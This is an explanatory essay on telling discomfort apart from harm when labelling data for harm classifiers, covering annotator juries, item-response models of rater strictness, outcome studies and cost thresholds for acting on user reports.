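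One woman called the job advert "very fair", then noticed on rereading that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people with perfect English. A second woman said a line in the beauty advert made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, but a third took the same line to mean that she was "not pretty enough for society". If the advert does harm by worsening people's dislike of their own skin, the woman who liked the line may be more at risk, and a discomfort rating would not show it.

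Arzberger and colleagues suggest letting annotators separate their emotional reactions from their evaluative claims, as the form above does. But the reflection in their study was demanding. Workers took 32 minutes on average to rate two texts, and some wrote almost nothing. In interviews afterwards, others described painful memories or guilt about their advantages.

The study had no comparison group and dealt with fairness rather than harm, so it can't show that reflection produces better labels. The experiment by Munir and colleagues suggests that reflection does change the labels. A cautious developer could collect ratings before and after reflection and keep both. Arzberger and colleagues themselves propose using the method only for high-stakes or morally complicated material.

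### How OpenAI and Anthropic describe harm

Annotators judging whether someone would be harmed need a definition of harm, and the large AI companies have published documents that come close to one. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed preventing "serious harm to users or others" as one of its goals. OpenAI was more explicit about upsetting ideas in an earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, where it wrote that no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. By that standard, a user's discomfort with a subject is no reason to refuse to discuss it.

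In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two of them bear on the difference between discomfort and harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences, while care is a separate value that includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social norms. A tactless reply that briefly hurts a grieving user would fit more naturally under care than under minimising harm.

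*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage from the new Spec that criticises models for optimising for "immediate approval" or privately deciding what someone "really" wants. In the passage's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

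Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on rules. It lists what Claude should weigh when an action might do harm, including how likely the harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. Anthropic also writes that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and that it doesn't want Claude to do this.

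Both companies therefore describe harm mainly in terms of consequences, and a complaint can be evidence of those consequences without being one of them. But these documents guide chatbots, and annotators would need more detailed instructions. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases, which is where annotators would most need help separating "upsetting" from "harmful".

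### Four ways to combine ten answers

Suppose ten annotators judge a joke about deaf people. Two of the annotators are deaf, and both flag it as harmful. Only one of the other eight does.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 out of 10, so the label is "harmless" |
| Full distribution | A score of 0.3 |
| Predicting each annotator | Separate predictions for all ten, including a flag from each deaf annotator |
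| Jury with half its seats for deaf people | 56% expected to flag it, so the label is "harmful" |

If three of ten annotators flag a joke, including both deaf annotators, a majority vote discards their objections. Keeping the full distribution preserves the size of the minority, but the score of 0.3 would be the same if any other three people had objected. Neither method shows a moderator that both deaf annotators flagged the joke.

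Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, argue that developers should choose openly whose judgement counts. They first train a model to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment, in much the same way as a streaming service predicts which films a subscriber will like. A developer then decides how many seats on a jury go to which groups. For each comment, the software draws annotators who fit those seats, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median result. In the example above, all the deaf annotators and one in eight of the others flagged the joke, so an evenly split jury would average

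$$\frac{1 + 1/8}{2} \approx 0.56$$

The team asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging whether comments are toxic. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people in the original data, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed the classification of 14% of comments.

Predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. Predicting individual ratings also reduced the error in predicting the combined label, from 0.41 to 0.27. So even a developer who wants a single overall score may gain by modelling the annotators separately.

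Standard tests can hide how much it matters whose labels are counted. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.73 when the test properly counted the labels of people outside the majority.

The 14% figure shows that juries change decisions, but not that they improve them, since nobody checked whether the newly flagged comments had hurt anyone. Multiplying a small group's influence by 31.5 also multiplies the quirks of its few members in the data. A company that wanted fewer removals could quietly appoint a lenient jury, though publishing the jury's composition would at least let outsiders object.

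Demographics may also be the wrong basis for assigning jury seats, since they poorly predict how an individual annotator will judge. A jury on harassment could instead include people who have been harassed, if the project asked annotators about that. Arzberger and colleagues also want to attach each annotator's reasons to the vote, so that developers can see who disagrees and why. Nobody has yet shown that this produces a more accurate classifier.

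Whichever method a developer chooses, it makes sense to keep every individual answer, because a developer who stores only the majority vote can't recover the answers behind it.

### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

Votes and averages give a flag from someone who objects to nearly everything the same weight as a flag from someone who hardly ever objects. Kennedy and colleagues tried to correct for this when they built the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 American online workers rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They used an item-response model, which estimates together how hateful each comment is and how readily each rater objects, much as exam boards use such models to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student.

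For a single yes-or-no question, the probability that rater $j$ flags item $i$ is

$$P(\text{flag}) = \sigma(\theta_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - s_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the item's level, $s_j$ is the rater's reporting threshold, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between them into a probability. When the two are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of flagging the item. The full model has extra terms because the workers answered ten questions, each with several possible answers. Each worker's batch included six comments from a shared reference set, and batches also overlapped in other ways. The overlap helps the software distinguish a rater who objects easily from one who happened to receive worse comments.

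Suppose Maria objects easily, with a threshold of −1, and Tom rarely does, with a threshold of 2. A mild comment has a level of 0, and a severe one has a level of 3.

| Chance of a flag | Mild comment | Severe comment |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | 73% | 98% |
| Tom | 12% | 73% |

If mild and severe comments are equally common and Maria flags one, the chance that it is severe is $0.98/(0.98+0.73)$, or about 57%. If Tom flags one, the chance is $0.73/(0.73+0.12)$, or about 86%. The lack of a flag is more informative when it comes from Maria, because a comment she doesn't flag has only a 6% chance of being severe, compared with 23% for one Tom doesn't flag.

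The comment scores and the estimates of raters' thresholds each reached a reliability of 94%, though Kennedy and colleagues point out that reliable ratings can still be biased.

The correction becomes dangerous when people object more because they are hurt more. Suppose Maria is deaf, and every comment in her batch is a joke about deaf people. Each one hurts her by an extra amount, $h$, so her true chance of flagging a comment is

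$$\sigma(\theta_i + h - s_j)$$

If Maria's threshold is 2, the same as Tom's, and $h$ is 3, she will give the same pattern of answers as someone with a threshold of −1 who isn't hurt any more than Tom, so we can't distinguish the two from their ratings. The standard model leaves out $h$, so it would record Maria as someone who objects easily and give her flags less weight, which would remove the signal that a harm classifier needs.

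The developer can partly solve this by estimating Maria's threshold from comments unrelated to deafness. If she flags those about as often as Tom does, her flags on the jokes aren't just a general habit, and the developer can give the jokes a higher level for deaf readers than for others. Anchoring vignettes could also help estimate her threshold, unless her own experience changes how she reads them. Even then, the remaining gap could reflect a stronger opinion about such jokes, a stronger feeling or an actual injury, and collecting more ratings won't settle which.

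### Finding out what happened to people

The simplest outcome check is to contact people later and ask about their lives instead of the message. A company could ask whether they slept badly, fell out with a friend or lost money in the month after a conversation. Follow-up surveys are cheap and can detect harms that nobody connected to a chatbot, as the French experiment on loneliness did. They still rely on self-report, and the people who are worst off may be the least likely to answer. The answers also need a comparison group, as reports of vaccine side effects do.

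Clinicians can judge whether someone has a disorder such as depression, but they often disagree. In the trials for the current American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, reported by Darrel Regier and colleagues in 2013, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patients. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and only 0.28 for major depression. One clinician's diagnosis of depression would therefore be a very noisy ground-truth label. Using two clinicians who don't know what the patient read online would be better, but they still couldn't tell whether an online comment had caused the depression, and most harms, such as a lost friendship, aren't disorders.

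Behaviour is useful evidence because people don't have to rate anything. Ivan Smirnov, Camelia Oprea and Markus Strohmaier (2023) examined 57 million comments on the talk pages of Wikipedia editors, using Perspective to identify the toxic ones. Editors who received a toxic comment were less active afterwards, each losing the equivalent of half a day to two days of activity in the short term, and were more likely to leave altogether. The original labelling lacked this kind of check, and the result supports the premise that toxic comments drive away at least some of their targets. However, a bitter dispute may lead an editor both to receive abuse and to quit, and leaving isn't always a harm.

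Randomly assigning people to different conditions is the best way to establish a cause, but it is also the method that ethics limits most. In 2012 Facebook changed the mix of emotional posts in the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether this affected the words they used in their own posts. The effects were tiny, but the study caused an outcry because the users hadn't knowingly agreed to take part. The journal that published it later added an expression of concern about consent.

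Researchers can ethically give consenting adults a flattering or neutral chatbot, with the right to stop at any time, but they can't send death threats to teenagers or have a chatbot encourage someone's suicidal thoughts. For serious harms, they can often randomly assign protection instead. A platform might offer a new harassment filter to half of the users who want it and make the rest wait a month. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) similarly paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks, which improved their well-being by 0.09 of a standard deviation on average. But these experiments measure the effect of a whole filter or platform, not of a single comment.

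Experiments also need a lot of people to detect small effects. As a rule of thumb, the number needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 needs about 1,600 people per group. If one sneering comment lowers someone's well-being by 0.01, a study of single comments would need 160,000 people per group, and might still miss the harm that builds up over six months. Outcome checks can therefore show whether a category of content or a product tends to harm people, but they can rarely confirm or correct a single label.

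The developer also has to follow up people who didn't complain, because checking only the complaints would reveal false alarms but no unreported harms.

### When a report should change what the system does

Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 outputs and later checks show that 50 of them harmed someone. People had reported 60% of the harmful outputs and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
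|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported** | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| **Not reported** | 20 | 855 | 875 |

Only 30 of the 125 reports (24%) point to a harmful output, and 20 harmful outputs went unreported. The reports are still useful, because a reported output is more than ten times as likely to be harmful as an unreported one (24% compared with 2.3%). Harm is so rare among unreported outputs that a team investigating 200 of them at random would expect to find only four or five harmful ones. The team could find more by oversampling outputs that look risky for other reasons, then weighting the results to estimate the overall rate.

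Whether a 24% chance of harm justifies a block depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $F$ be the cost of blocking a harmless output, $M$ the cost of letting a harmful one through, and $p$ the chance that an output is harmful. If a block fully prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so a report is enough to justify a block. If a miss is twice as bad, the threshold is 33%, and a report isn't enough.

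Another option is for staff to review all 125 reports. Suppose this costs 40 units in staff time, and reviewers catch 24 of the 30 harmful outputs but wrongly block 10 of the 95 harmless ones. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the total costs are as follows:

| Policy | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 5 | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | **50** | 250 | 500 | 5,000 |
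| Review reported outputs | 76 | **180** | 310 | 2,650 |
| Block reported outputs | 115 | 195 | **295** | 2,095 |
| Block everything | 950 | 950 | 950 | **950** |

Each policy has the lowest total in one of the columns, even though the reports are the same in all of them. Review has the lowest total when a miss counts between about 2 and 7.5 times as much as a false alarm. Above that, the staff time and the six harmful outputs that reviewers let through together outweigh the 85 false alarms they prevent. When a miss counts more than about 43 times as much, blocking all 1,000 outputs has a lower total than relying on reports, because the 20 unreported harms make up most of the total for any policy that relies on reports. Blocking everything would mean withdrawing the feature until the developer had a better way to find those harms.

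The weight given to each kind of error is a value judgement, and a developer should write these weights down before training begins. The severity field on the label form can help, because it lets the developer give more weight to errors involving serious or permanent harms. It also matters who is affected by the errors, because if false alarms fall mostly on speakers of African American English, a low average burden can hide a heavy burden on them.

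Some responses cost less than a block when they go wrong, so they can be justified by weaker evidence.

| Situation | Response to a report |
|---|---|
| The harm could be grave and permanent, such as instructions for an overdose sent to a suicidal user | Block immediately and review afterwards |
| The user may lack a fact that would change their decision, such as signs that a message is a scam | Warning |
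| People want different things, and other people don't bear the cost, as with swearing or gory films | User setting |
| The message could be serious, but its meaning depends on context | Human review |
| The content is useful and the discomfort is probably brief, as with accurate criticism of an essay | No restriction, but keep the report |

Warnings should contain information people can use. The evidence on trigger warnings gives little reason to expect that a vague notice about upsetting content will make anyone less upset. A user setting works well for differences in taste, because Maria can hide swearing without hiding it from Tom. But it does little to protect refugees from posts inciting attacks on them, because readers who enjoy those posts will leave the filter off, and the refugees can't turn it on for them.

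A report is worth keeping even if the developer decides not to act on it. One complaint about a remark on someone's accent may not justify action, but 200 such complaints from the same person over six months could show that harm is building up.

### Does asking for evidence silence people who are hurt?

People who face abuse have good reason to distrust requests for proof of injury. Teresa Harris lost her first case partly because the trial judge looked for serious psychological damage, and patients like Isabel Jordan got less help because doctors couldn't find a cause for their pain. An outcome check can take years, and if a platform does nothing until the results arrive, the people it is studying remain exposed to the abuse in the meantime.

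In *Harris*, the Supreme Court didn't require proof of psychological injury. A platform can follow that ruling by acting at once on a credible report when the action is easy and reversible. Someone who says that a stranger's messages distress her should be able to block him without explaining why. Someone who reports threats should get a quick human review without needing a diagnosis first. The 24% in the example is more than enough to justify either response.

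Outcome checks are for a different decision, whether to teach a model that every similar message harms everyone. The company should have to gather that evidence because it has the data and the money, and it should study whole categories of messages instead of cross-examining the people who complain. These checks can also help people whose complaints others dismiss. When Jacob Bor and colleagues linked police killings to worse mental health among Black Americans, they strengthened the case that the harm was real.

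This doesn't fully answer the objection, because small groups may never get a conclusive study. If detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes 6,400 people in each group, researchers may be unable to recruit enough deaf teenagers who use one particular app. A company that treated the lack of a study as proof of safety would leave these teenagers with less protection because there are few of them. To protect them, the company would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as detailed interviews, changes in behaviour and studies of similar groups, and accept more false alarms until it has something better.
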